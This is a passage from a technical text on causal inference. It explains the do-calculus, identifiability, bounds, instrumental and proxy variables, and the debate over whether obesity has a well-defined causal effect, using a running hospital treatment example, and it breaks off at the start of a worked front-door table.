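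The Markov condition on experiments, unlike the graph condition of the same name, is stated without a graph. For two variables with nothing else in the system, it becomes P(x, y) = P(x | do(y)) × P(y | do(x)). We can test it on the hospital's records of treatment and recovery with the severity column missing. Treatment comes before recovery, so setting recovery, if that were possible, would not change treatment, and P(X=1 | do(y)) stays at 0.5. We can get P(y | do(x)) from a trial.

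| | Share in the records | Product of the two experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 0.29 | 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 |
| Treated, not recovered | 0.21 | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 |
| Untreated, recovered | 0.35 | 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 |
| Untreated, not recovered | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 |

The columns differ, which reveals a hidden common cause, severity. The condition would hold if severity were included as a third variable. Tian and Pearl emphasise that the test needs only three distributions and no knowledge of the graph. If researchers are certain that no hidden common cause exists, a violation instead means that the experiments used different populations or conditions, or that an intervention had side effects.

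The truncated factorisation directly implies that every causal Bayesian network satisfies the conditions. Their proof of the converse constructs the network. For each variable V_i, it takes as parents a smallest set of other variables such that setting them has the same effect on V_i as setting all the other variables. Applying the Markov condition repeatedly then splits every distribution in the collection into one factor for each variable that has not been set, and each factor equals P(v_i | pa_i). The truncated factorisation therefore holds for the whole collection.

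Tian and Pearl also prove that the graph built in this way is unique. If two different smallest sets worked for a variable, the variables they share would work too, so neither set would be the smallest. A full set of experiments would therefore fit only one of the hospital's two rival graphs. Nobody runs all 59,049 experiments, so in practice the conditions are useful for catching inconsistencies among a few. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* later looked for conditions that people could judge one piece at a time.

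### Inequalities when variables are hidden

With hidden common causes, effectiveness and recursiveness still hold but the Markov condition fails, as in the hospital without its severity column. Tian, Kang and Pearl (2006), in *A Characterization of Interventional Distributions in Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, found what replaces it. One replacement, directionality, requires that the variables can be put in an order such that intervening on a variable never changes the joint distribution of earlier ones. The other is a family of inequalities. For every set A of variables,

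Σ_B (−1)^|B| P(a, b | do(r)) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all sets B of variables outside A (including the empty set), |B| is the number of variables in B, and R again stands for the rest.

The inequalities express the fact that probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Take X → Y with a hidden variable U that influences both. For any value u, the product (1 − P(x | u)) × (1 − P(y | x, u)) cannot be negative. Multiplying out and averaging over U gives

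1 − P(x | do(y)) − P(y | do(x)) + P(x, y) ≥ 0

A similar argument gives P(y | do(x)) ≥ P(x, y). For the hospital without its severity column, these two inequalities put P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) between 0.29 and 0.79. Of every thousand patients, 290 took the drug and recovered and 210 took it and did not, and a trial that gave everyone the drug would leave those results unchanged. The other 500 did not take the drug, and if given it, they might all recover or all fail to. The same reasoning puts P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) between 0.35 and 0.85, so we cannot tell from the records whether the drug helps. But if a trial found a recovery rate of 0.85 with the drug, which is above the upper bound of 0.79, then either the trial did not set X cleanly in the same population or the system contains feedback.

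Tian and colleagues prove that a semi-Markovian model could have produced a collection of experiments exactly when the four properties hold. They also use the inequalities to bound the results of experiments that nobody has run. Suppose that in a trial giving everyone drug B, 72 per cent of patients also choose to take drug A and recover, and that in a trial giving everyone drug A, 72 per cent also choose to take B and recover. Outside any trial, 57.6 per cent take both and recover. Then at least 72 + 72 − 57.6 = 86.4 per cent would recover in a trial giving everyone both drugs. This bound holds for any graph, any order of the variables and any hidden causes.

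### Mechanisms that cannot be changed separately

For some variables, modularity fails by definition. Casini and colleagues (2021) discuss the classic example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The effect of raising the total to a given level depends on which kind goes up. Data on the total alone cannot determine this effect, since P(heart disease | total) reflects the mixture of the two kinds that people in the records had.

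Putting all three variables in the graph does not help. The total is the sum of LDL and HDL, so nobody can change it while holding both fixed. Positivity also fails, since a total of 200 never occurs with an LDL level of 150 and an HDL level of 80. The solution is to leave the total out of the graph and ask about the effects of LDL and HDL separately.

Other variables are distinct from their causes, but people can change them only by changing those causes. Pearl (2018) gives the example of gas pressure in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*. An engineer can change the volume, temperature or amount of gas in a tyre, and the pressure follows by the ideal gas law. Pearl argues that it still makes sense to talk about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is. He is surely right, because the ride depends on the pressure and hardly at all on how it came about. If the engineer raised the pressure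 by heating the tyre until the rubber softened, the softer rubber would also change the ride, and the graph would need an arrow from temperature to the ride.

Cartwright, who objected to the causal Markov condition, has a related objection to the do-operator. According to Pearl, she argues in *Hunting Causes and Using Them* that people evaluating a policy want to know what would happen if it were in place, including its side effects. Pearl replies that a model can also represent side effects if the modeller describes them, and that scientists often want to know the effect of the ideal intervention. A law can stop cigarette advertising but not smoking itself. Researchers still estimate the effect of smoking on cancer because it is a stable biological fact that carries over between countries, while the effect of an advertising ban depends on how susceptible people are to advertisements. Pearl's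 reply works for smoking because a great deal of evidence shows that smoking harms people in the same way whatever made them start. A policy analyst still has to work out how the ban would affect smoking and everything else.

### "The effect of obesity"

The longest-running argument about such interventions concerns body weight. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) argued that studies linking obesity to mortality violate consistency, the condition that a person who happened to get a treatment has the same outcome they would have had if someone had assigned it. They objected that the studies never specify how body mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height) would change, and that different ways of changing it may lead to different mortality in the same person at the same BMI.

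*Causal Inference* illustrates the problem with a man named Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. In one universe he gains the weight by exercising less, and he dies of a heart attack at 49. In another he gains it by eating more, and he has no fatal heart attack before 50. So "gaining 20 kilograms" does not determine what happens to him. Taking a weight-loss pill, by contrast, is a well-defined treatment. Hernán and Robins don't require every detail of a treatment to be specified. A study of running need not say whether people run clockwise around the park, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference, though they could be wrong.

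Pearl answers that P(death | do(obesity)) refers to a minimal intervention, not to diets or exercise. This intervention sets obesity and leaves everything else intact, including the processes that respond to obesity. He imagines nature performing it, for instance by raising the fat content of a muscle by one per cent. He also points out that, by Hernán and Taubman's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, since the effect depends on how someone changes it, yet doctors measure blood pressure all the time.

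*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* raises a similar worry, that under this standard states such as hypertension or carrying a BRCA1 mutation could no longer count as causes, contrary to much successful practice in the field. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* replies that a hypothetical intervention has to be specific but doesn't have to be feasible. This answers the objection about mutations, since it is clear enough what changing one gene would mean, but it helps less with hypertension.

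In Pearl (2019), *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, he explains how the effect of something nobody can set directly might still be useful. Suppose that a diet I affects life expectancy Y only by changing cholesterol X, and that X and Y have no hidden common cause. Then

E(Y | do(i)) = Σ_x P(x | do(i)) E(Y | do(x))

where E stands for the average. If setting cholesterol would make no difference to life expectancy, then no diet that works only through cholesterol can make a difference either, including diets that nobody has invented yet. If a trial finds that a diet does more than the formula allows, the excess must come from the diet's other effects. Claims about do(x) can therefore be wrong in ways that experiments on other variables would expose.

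The truncated factorisation helps to separate two problems that people in this debate tend to conflate. First, diet, exercise and illness may each affect both a person's weight and, by some other route, their chance of dying. That makes them parents of weight, and an analyst who has measured them can adjust for them in the ordinary way. Second, BMI may not capture what the body responds to. Two people with the same BMI can have very different amounts of muscle and fat, just as two people with the same total cholesterol can have different amounts of LDL. Adjusting for the causes of BMI doesn't fix that. Pearl accepts that BMI is only a rough proxy and that obesity should be represented by several factors. So Hernán and Taubman seem right about studies that measured only BMI, and Pearl seems right that a suitable set of bodily measurements would have effects of its own, whether or not anyone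 could change them directly.

Experiments could narrow the disagreement. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a proposal to assign people at random to several programmes that reduce weight by different means. If the programmes all improved health to a similar degree, it would be more plausible that the weight loss itself was responsible. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* states the general requirement that versions of an exposure may differ only in ways that don't meaningfully change its effect on the outcome.

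### Making the regime a variable

In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, the statistician Philip Dawid states modularity without the do-operator, as a set of independences that can be read off a graph. He adds a variable F_X that labels the regime. F_X = 1 means someone gives the drug, F_X = 0 means someone withholds it, and F_X = ∅ means nobody intervenes and the doctors choose as usual. F_X has no probability distribution because it is a decision, not a chance event. It appears in the graph as a square node with an arrow into X.

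In the hospital graph, d-separation gives two independences. Severity is independent of F_X, so patients are as severely ill in a trial as in the records. Recovery is independent of F_X given X and Z, so a severe patient who takes the drug has the same chance of recovery whoever decided on it. Under F_X = 1, the recovery rate is the sum over z of P(z | F_X = 1) × P(Y=1 | X=1, z, F_X = 1), and the two independences let us replace both factors with their values from the records, which again gives 0.70. Conditioning on X alone would not work, because X is a collider between F_X and severity, so conditioning on it opens the path from F_X through severity to recovery.

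The regime node also distinguishes the two causal models in the hospital example, which were indistinguishable as ordinary Bayesian networks. Severity is independent of F_X if it influences treatment, but if treatment influences severity, then severity depends on F_X and becomes independent of F_X only given X. A single trial that recorded severity would show which model is correct.

Dawid's version assumes less than a causal Bayesian network does. Its graph has a regime node for treatment but none for severity, so it implies nothing about what would happen if someone changed how ill the patients were. The arrow from severity to recovery could represent a mere association. Pearl used explicit intervention variables in 1993, and Dawid writes that he cannot see why Pearl dropped them. Dawid's version mostly adds clarity. Researchers with only observational records still have to argue that the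 two regimes share the same factors, and Dawid concedes that the simplest assumption of this kind is often hard to justify.

For obesity, the analyst would first have to name the regimes, perhaps a diet programme and an exercise programme. An arrow from the regime to weight would represent the programme's effect on weight, and a second arrow from the regime to death would represent any effect on mortality that doesn't go through weight. If the programmes changed mortality only as much as their effects on weight predicted, the analyst could delete the second arrow and talk about the effect of weight.

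## What it means for an effect to be identifiable

The truncated factorisation gives the effect of a treatment when the records include all of the treatment's parents. If a parent is missing, another formula may still work, as in Cochran's fumigation problem, or no formula may exist. To prove that none exists, we need a definition of identifiability that doesn't depend on whether anyone has found a formula. Tian and Pearl call the effect of X on Y identifiable from a causal graph if any two models with that graph and the same positive P(V) also have the same P(y | do(x)). "Positive" means that every combination of values of the measured variables has a probability above zero.

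The two models may differ in everything else, including the number of hidden variables, their distributions and the functions that connect them to the measured ones. A formula that uses only P(V) gives the same number for both models, so it can't be correct for both if the effect differs between them. An effect with a correct formula is therefore identifiable.

In *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, Shpitser and Pearl (2008) define identifiability relative to a set of assumptions, usually a causal graph, and a body of data, usually P(V). Further assumptions or data can rule out models that give different values for the effect, so an effect that isn't identifiable from the graph and P(V) alone may become identifiable.

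### Two models with the same records

The simplest graph with a non-identifiable effect is X → Y with X ↔ Y, which is the hospital's graph without the severity column. To prove the effect is not identifiable, let the hidden variable U be a fair coin and let X = U. In one model, Y = U xor X, which is 1 when exactly one of U and X is 1. In the other, Y is always 0. The second model fits the graph because edges allow influences but don't require them.

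| U | X in the records | Y in the records, both models | Y after do(X=1), xor model | Y after do(X=1), constant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the observational data X always equals U, so U xor X is always 0 and both models have the same P(V). Setting X to 1 breaks the link between X and U. In the xor model, Y is then 1 whenever U is 0, which happens half the time, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 1/2. In the constant model, this probability is 0.

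This proof has a gap because Y=1 never occurs in the records, so P(V) is not positive. We can repair it by adding an independent disturbance that flips Y one time in ten in both models. Now Y=1 in a tenth of the records whatever the value of X, and all four combinations of X and Y occur. The probability of Y=1 after do(X=1) is 0.5 in the xor model and 0.1 in the constant model. Such repairs are not always this easy. In *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem*, Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2022) found that a published proof about combining several experiments relied on models with zero probabilities, and they had to replace the proof.

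They also show why the definition requires positivity. Suppose that two treatments, X1 and X2, both copy the same hidden coin, so they always match in the records. Each treatment may influence its own outcome, Y1 or Y2, and another hidden variable influences both outcomes. In the first of their models only X1 has an effect, and in the second only X2 does. In both models, Y1 and Y2 agree with probability 5/9 if the treatment that has an effect is 0 and 4/9 if it is 1. The two models produce identical records, but if someone sets X1 to 0 and X2 to 1, the probability of agreement is 5/9 in the first model and 4/9 in the second. The do-calculus would still produce a formula for this graph, but the formula conditions on a combination of treatments that never occurs. The do-calculus doesn't need every combination to be possible, though. Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2006 that it is enough for each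 treatment value to have some chance of occurring given the treatment's measured parents.

The hospital's two causal stories are another such pair. Without the severity column, both fit the same graph and the same records, but the drug helps in one and harms in the other. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves more generally that if some people did not receive an action, and we assume nothing about why, the data are always compatible with more than one effect of that action.

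In the smoking graph, measuring tar makes the effect of smoking on cancer identifiable even though a hidden common cause affects both. The general structure that prevents identification is called a hedge, and its smallest example is X → Y with X ↔ Y.

### Identification and estimation

The definition assumes that P(V) is known exactly, which would take an infinite number of records. Estimating P(V), or a quantity that depends on it, from a finite sample is a separate problem. With 500 treated patients, the margin of error on their recovery rate of 0.58 is about 4 percentage points, and with 500,000 it is about a seventh of a point. But if nobody recorded severity, the larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of 0.58, when the right answer is 0.70.

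*Causal Inference and Data-Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) therefore puts identification first. Once there is a formula, researchers can estimate it by matching similar people, by weighting or with deep neural networks, but a better estimator can't make up for a missing formula. Even with a formula, the estimate can be poor, as when splitting patients by twenty yes-or-no parents would leave most groups empty.

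Testing a model on held-out data does not detect the problem, because held-out data come from the same P(V). In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26 per cent of cases, as often as the colour-based labels did. The paper proves that more data of the same kind would not have helped. If two models fit the data but give different answers for some share of interventions, any method that learns only from those data has a worst-case error rate of at least half that share.

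### The causal hierarchy theorem

So far the graph has been given. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses the ladder of seeing, doing and imagining to examine how much can be learned without one. For a given system, a rung collapses into a lower one if every model that matches the system on the lower rung also matches it on the higher rung. If doing collapsed into seeing, observational data would determine the result of every experiment. The paper's causal hierarchy theorem states that, for a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability of any collapse is zero.

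The theorem is even stronger for the step from observing to acting, which is the step that concerns the do-calculus, because observational data alone never determine the effects of all actions. The proof again builds a rival model. If any of the variables are dependent, the rival can have a single hidden variable that determines all of them. In the hospital example, this variable would fix each patient's severity, treatment and recovery together, with every combination as frequent as it is in the records. The rival then fits the records, but treatment has no effect in it, so 64 per cent of patients recover whether everyone gets the drug or nobody does.

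If the variables are independent, the rival model contains an effect that the records don't show. Suppose that half the patients take a drug, and that half recover both among those who take it and among those who don't. The drug could be useless, but Bareinboim and colleagues construct a model with the same records in which a quarter of the patients would recover only if they took the drug, and those patients never take it. Giving the drug to everyone would then raise recovery from 1/2 to 3/4.

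The theorem still allows observational data to answer some causal questions. If everyone already takes a drug, P(Y | do(X=1)) equals P(Y), although the data don't show what would happen without the drug. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes the theorem as showing that some interventional questions have no answer in observational data, and it measures how much can be missing. As variables are added in the family of models it studies, a complete description of the observational answers can stay the same length, while a description of the interventional answers grows in proportion to the number of pairs of variables.

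The word "almost" is needed only for going from experiments to counterfactuals. Experiments determine every counterfactual if Y simply copies X, but usually they don't. For example, if half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may affect nobody, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved that no assumption strong enough to answer all such questions from experimental data can be verified statistically, even with unlimited experiments.

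Bareinboim and colleagues say that their theorem is not a general impossibility result, since a causal graph can supply information that the data lack. In the hospital example, the fate model requires bidirected edges among severity, treatment and recovery. The hospital's graph has none, so accepting the graph rules out that model.

### Bounds

An effect that isn't identifiable may still have limits. For the hospital without its severity column, we found that P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) lies between 0.29 and 0.79 and P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) between 0.35 and 0.85. The economist Charles Manski derived such bounds in 1990 by splitting the population into those who took the treatment and those who did not, as *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains:

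P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.58 × 0.5 + q × 0.5

Here q is the recovery rate that the untreated patients would have had with the drug. It is 0.82 in the hospital, but without the severity column we know only that it lies between 0 and 1.

Subtracting the extremes puts the effect of the drug between −0.56 and 0.44. This interval has a width of 1, compared with 2 without data. For a yes-or-no outcome, the width is always 1 and the interval always includes zero, so these bounds alone can never show whether a treatment helps. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran in 1953 used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers and gave them up as too conservative.

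Extra assumptions narrow the bounds. If the drug never harms anyone, everyone who recovered in the records would also have recovered with the drug, so the recovery rate with the drug is at least 0.64. By the same reasoning, the rate without it is at most 0.64, and the effect lies between 0 and 0.44. But the lower bound of 0 only restates the assumption, and whether the drug is harmful was part of the question.

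A more modest assumption is that the doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so that under the same treatment, the treated patients would on average do no better than the untreated ones. Then q is at least 0.58, and the treated patients would have recovered at a rate of at most 0.70 without the drug. The effect is therefore at least 0.58 − 0.70 = −0.12, so the raw difference in recovery rates is a lower bound. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) discusses both kinds of assumption and advises dropping any that the data contradict.

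Sometimes one treatment's effect is identifiable and another's isn't. Suppose a hospital chooses 5 per cent of its patients by lottery to get no drug, and doctors choose between two drugs for the rest. The lottery group's recovery rate tells us what the recovery rate would be if nobody got a drug, but the effect of either drug remains unknown. *On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability* (2025) proves that P(Y | do(X=x)) can be identifiable for one value of x even if it isn't for all of them. In this example, that depends on assuming that hidden causes don't affect whether a patient gets no drug, which an ordinary causal graph can't express.

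### Instruments

Economists often also make assumptions about the shape of the functions. Hünermund and Bareinboim recommend doing this only if the graph alone is not enough to identify the effect, because economic theory doesn't always justify such assumptions.

The best-known case is the instrument, a variable that influences the treatment, shares no hidden cause with the outcome and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose the hospital's computer shows doctors an alert suggesting the drug for a randomly chosen half of patients. The graph is A → X → Y with X ↔ Y, where A is the alert. This graph alone does not make the effect of X on Y identifiable. But suppose we also assume that the drug's effect is linear, Y = βX + U, where U may be related to X but not to A. Then the alert changes the average of Y by β times the amount by which it changes the average of X, so

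β = [E(Y | A=1) − E(Y | A=0)] / [E(X | A=1) − E(X | A=0)]

Suppose the alert raises the probability of treatment from 0.7 to 0.9 for severe patients and from 0.1 to 0.3 for mild ones. These figures agree with the hospital's overall records. Treatment rises from 40 to 60 per cent and recovery from 62.5 to 65.5 per cent. Dividing the rise in recovery by the rise in treatment gives 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.15, which is the right answer.

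The formula works here partly by luck. The drug raises recovery by 20 points in severe patients and 10 points in mild ones, whereas the equation assumes the same effect for everyone. The ratio is still right because the alert changed treatment equally in both groups. If the alert had changed treatment only for mild patients, the ratio would have been 0.10, and nobody could have detected the error without the severity column.

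In the 1990s, Alexander Balke and Pearl found the tightest possible bounds without assuming linearity. They noted that, whatever the hidden variable is, a patient can respond to the alert in only four ways: always take the drug, never take it, take it only with an alert or take it only without one. There are also four ways to respond to the drug (always recover, never recover, recover only with it or recover only without it), which makes sixteen types of patient. Each probability in the records is a sum of the shares of some of these types, and so is each interventional probability. A computer can therefore find the largest and smallest effects among the mixes of types that fit the records. If no mix fits, A is not a valid instrument.

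For the hospital with alerts, the recovery rate would be between 0.36 and 0.76 if every patient took the drug and between 0.405 and 0.805 if none did. The lower bound of 0.36 is the share of patients with an alert who took the drug and recovered. Since the alerts were random, at least that share of all patients would recover if everyone took it. The effect lies between −0.445 and 0.355, an interval that includes zero. Its width is at most the share of patients with an alert who went untreated plus the share of patients without one who got the drug, here 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If 95 per cent of each group in a trial followed their assignment, the width would be at most 0.1.

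### Proxy variables

Sometimes the data omit the common cause but include a symptom of it. Suppose the records don't include severity, but a nurse noted whether each patient looked severely ill, and the note is right nine times in ten. Adjusting for the note as if it were severity gives recovery rates of 0.64 with the drug and 0.62 without it, so this estimate misses most of the drug's benefit.

If we know how often the note is wrong, we can correct for the errors. Of every thousand patients, 290 took the drug and recovered, of whom 189 have a note marked "severe" and 101 have a note marked "mild". If s and m are the true numbers of severe and mild patients among them, then 0.9s + 0.1m = 189 and 0.1s + 0.9m = 101, which gives s = 200 and m = 90, as in the original table. Repeating this for the other combinations of treatment and outcome restores the rest of the table, and the usual adjustment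 then gives 0.70 and 0.55.

With a second nurse's note, we don't need the error rates. Assume that the notes don't influence treatment or recovery, and that the two nurses' errors are independent of each other and of everything else. We give each treated patient a score, a if the first note says "severe" and b if it says "mild", and choose a and b so that the average score equals the recovery rate in each group defined by the second note. Among treated patients whom the second nurse called severe, 51.1 per cent recovered and the first nurse agreed about 87.8 per cent of them. Among those whom the second nurse called mild, 77.7 per cent recovered and the first nurse called 34.6 per cent severe. So

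0.878a + 0.122b = 0.511

0.346a + 0.654b = 0.777

and the solution is a = 0.45 and b = 0.95. These scores average 0.5 among severe patients and 0.9 among mild ones, which are the true recovery rates with the drug. The first nurse called half of all patients severe, so the average over everyone is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.70.

This method, which epidemiologists call proximal causal inference, requires notes at least as detailed as the hidden variable. If severity had three levels, two-valued notes would not be enough, and we could not tell that from the records. The notes also have to be reasonably accurate. If the nurses were nearly guessing, the two equations would be almost the same, and small errors in the recorded rates would produce large errors in a and b.

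## The three rules of the do-calculus

We use the do-calculus to rewrite an expression about an experiment, such as P(y | do(x)), in steps. Each step replaces the expression with another that must equal it in every model with the given causal graph. If we reach an expression without do(), we can compute it from the observational distribution, so the effect is identifiable and the expression is its formula.

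The expressions in a do-calculus derivation often combine setting some variables with observing others. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability that Y=y among the cases in which Z turns out to equal z after someone has set X to x. It equals P(y, z | do(x)) / P(z | do(x)).

### The rules

Each rule is an equation that holds if the causal graph passes a d-separation test after we delete some of its arrows. Let X, Y, Z and W be disjoint sets of variables, where X and W may be empty. Deleting the arrows into a variable also deletes its bidirected edges, while deleting the arrows out of it leaves them in place.

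Rule 1 lets us insert or delete an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.

Rule 2 lets us exchange an action for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z.

Rule 3 lets us insert or delete an action:

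P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows into any member of Z that is not an ancestor of a member of W. We look for these ancestors after deleting the arrows into X.

Rule 1 is ordinary d-separation applied after an intervention. Setting X replaces the equation for X and leaves the other disturbances independent of one another. The altered model is therefore still a causal model, with a graph that lacks the arrows into X, so the soundness theorem for d-separation applies to it.

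Rule 1 can remove a variable that still predicts the outcome in the records, as the hospital's alerts do. Without the severity column, the graph is A → X → Y with X ↔ Y. If a trial gave everyone the drug, 70 per cent would recover with or without an alert. This follows from Rule 1, because deleting the arrows into X leaves A connected to nothing. In the records, 60 per cent of treated patients with an alert recover, but only 55 per cent of those without one. Treatment is a collider on the path A → X ↔ Y, so a treated patient without an alert is more likely to be a severe case.

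Rule 2 states when we can treat people who happened to get a treatment as if they had been assigned to it. After we delete the arrows out of the treatment, any remaining association between it and the outcome comes from back-door paths, which start with an arrow into the treatment. If the data include severity, deleting X → Y leaves X ← Z → Y, and conditioning on severity blocks that path. The recovery rate of 0.5 among severe patients who took the drug is therefore the rate a trial would find among severe patients. If we don't condition on severity, the path stays open and the rule does not apply, which is why 0.58 is not the rate a trial would find.

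Rule 3 covers actions that do not change the distribution in question. In the hospital graph, giving everyone the drug does not change how ill they were beforehand. Deleting the arrows into X leaves X → Y ← Z, where the collider Y blocks the path between X and Z, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z).

Rule 3 would be false without the condition on ancestors of W. Suppose that smoking stains the fingers of every smoker and of nobody else and, contrary to fact, that smoking does not cause cancer but a hidden genotype makes both more likely. The graph is stains ← smoking ↔ cancer. People with stained fingers are smokers, so they carry the genotype more often and have more cancer than average. If someone made everybody smoke, everybody would have stained fingers, and the cancer rate among them would be the average one. So P(cancer | do(smoking), stains) differs from P(cancer | stains). If we deleted the edge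 smoking ↔ cancer before testing for d-separation, the rule would wrongly imply that these probabilities are equal. Smoking is an ancestor of stains, so Rule 3 keeps the edge and the test correctly fails.

Pearl proves Rules 2 and 3 by adding a regime variable F with an arrow into Z, like the ones in Dawid's graphs. Rule 2 holds if Y is independent of F given X, Z and W, because then it makes no difference to Y whether someone set Z or Z took its value naturally. Every path from F begins F → Z. If the path leaves Z by an outgoing arrow, Z is the middle of a chain, and conditioning on Z blocks the path. If the path leaves Z against an incoming arrow, Z is a collider, so conditioning on Z opens it and the path continues along a back-door path to Y. The condition in Rule 2 is that X and W block all these back-door paths.

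For Rule 3, Y must be independent of F given X and W but not Z. Paths from F that leave Z by an outgoing arrow are open at Z, so X and W must block them further on. Paths that leave Z against an incoming arrow are closed at Z, which is a collider on them, unless W contains a descendant of Z. So we may ignore the arrows into Z only if W contains no such descendant, which is the condition on ancestors. Pearl credits this argument to his student David Galles.

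In the discussion printed with the paper, Stephen Fienberg, Clark Glymour and Peter Spirtes added that none of the three conditions can be weakened. Whenever a rule's condition fails, some distribution that fits the graph violates that rule's equation.

### Adjustment and the back-door criterion

The calculation that gave the hospital's trial result takes three lines in the do-calculus:

1. P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)), by the ordinary laws of probability.
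2. P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z), by Rule 2, because severity blocks the back-door path.
3. P(z | do(x)) = P(z), by Rule 3, because the drug does not influence severity.

Substituting lines 2 and 3 into line 1 gives Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), which is 0.70 for the treated and 0.55 for the untreated, as before. This is the adjustment formula, and the derivation works for any set of variables Z that satisfies the back-door criterion:

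- no member of Z is a descendant of X, and
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X.

Line 2 needs the second condition, and line 3 needs the first. If no member of Z is a descendant of X, any path that leaves X by an outgoing arrow and ends in Z contains a collider, which blocks the path because the conditioning set is empty.

The back-door criterion shows which variables can replace an unmeasured parent. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013; originally a 1995 conference paper) uses the example of a garden sprinkler. The season influences whether the sprinkler is on and whether it rains, and both of these wet the pavement. Suppose nobody recorded the season, which is the sprinkler's only parent. The only back-door path is sprinkler ← season → rain → wet pavement, and rain blocks it, so adjusting for rain is enough to compute the sprinkler's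 effect on the pavement.

Statisticians had already stated the same requirement without graphs. In 1983 Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin called it ignorability, meaning that among patients with the same covariates, the treatment a patient got must be independent of how that patient would have fared under each treatment. Few people can judge such a statement directly, and Fienberg, Glymour and Spirtes remark that even experts often misjudge which independences follow from their assumptions. With the back-door criterion, researchers instead state which variables influence which and then trace paths in the resulting graph.

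The back-door criterion is sufficient for adjustment but not necessary. Shpitser and colleagues give the example of a drug X, its outcome Y and long-term alcohol abuse Z, in a study that doesn't record whether the drinking began before or after the drug was taken. If it came before, it may affect both treatment and outcome, and adjusting for it is necessary. If it came after, its only edge is X → Z, since the outcome was measured too soon for the drinking to affect it. Z is then a descendant of X and fails the criterion. But Z is independent of Y given X, so P(y | x, z) = P(y | x), and the adjustment formula gives P(y | x), which is the correct effect in that graph. A researcher who doesn't know the order of events can therefore adjust for alcohol abuse and get the correct effect in either case.

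Their complete criterion is less restrictive. Z must block every non-causal path from X to Y, and it must not contain any variable other than X that lies on a causal path from X to Y, or any descendant of such a variable. (With several treatments, the definition must also specify which causal paths count.) Adjusting for Z is correct in every model with the graph if Z meets these conditions, and wrong in at least one if it doesn't. They also show that ignorability holds whenever Z meets their criterion, so no weaker assumption could justify adjustment in models made of structural equations.

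Both criteria assume that the graph is known. In *A Generalized Back-Door Criterion*, Maathuis and Colombo (2015) adapted the back-door criterion to cases where the data identify only a class of graphs that imply the same independences. They treat any path from X to Y as a back-door path unless it begins with an arrow from X to a variable that cannot share an unmeasured common cause with X.

### The front-door formula

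In the smoking graph, X is smoking, Z is tar and Y is cancer, and the edges are X → Z → Y and X ↔ Y. No adjustment works here, because no measured variable lies on the path X ↔ Y to block it, and tar is on the causal path. Textbooks also used to warn against adjusting for anything the treatment affects. Pearl's front-door formula nevertheless uses tar to compute the effect of smoking.

In outline, the derivation finds the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer, and then combines them.

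1. P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | do(x)) P(y | do(x), z), by the laws of probability.
2. P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x), by Rule 2. Without the arrows out of X, the only path from X to Z is X ↔ Y ← Z, which is blocked at the collider Y.
3. P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), do(z)), by Rule 2 used in reverse. Without the arrows into X and out of Z, nothing connects to Y.
4. P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(z)), by Rule 3. Without the arrows into X and Z, the only edge left is Z → Y, so X is separated from Y.
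5. P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | do(z), x′) P(x′ | do(z)), by the laws of probability.
6. P(x′ | do(z)) = P(x′), by Rule 3. Without the arrows into Z, the path Z → Y ↔ X is blocked at the collider Y.
7. P(y | do(z), x′) = P(y | z, x′), by Rule 2. Without the arrow out of Z, the only path is Z ← X ↔ Y, and knowing X blocks it.

Putting the pieces together gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

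The symbol x′ runs over all the values of X in the records, whatever value x someone sets. Lines 5 to 7 use the back-door adjustment again, this time for the effect of tar, adjusting for smoking. Line 3 is surprising because it adds a second action, do(z). We need this step because no rule removes do(x) from P(y | do(x), z) directly.

Pearl's general front-door criterion requires that Z intercept every directed path from X to Y, that there be no open back-door path from X to Z, and that X block every back-door path from Z to Y.

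### A worked example

Suppose that the records of a thousand people show the following. The figures are invented, and real cancer rates are far lower.

| | Tar (Z=1) | No tar (Z=0) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
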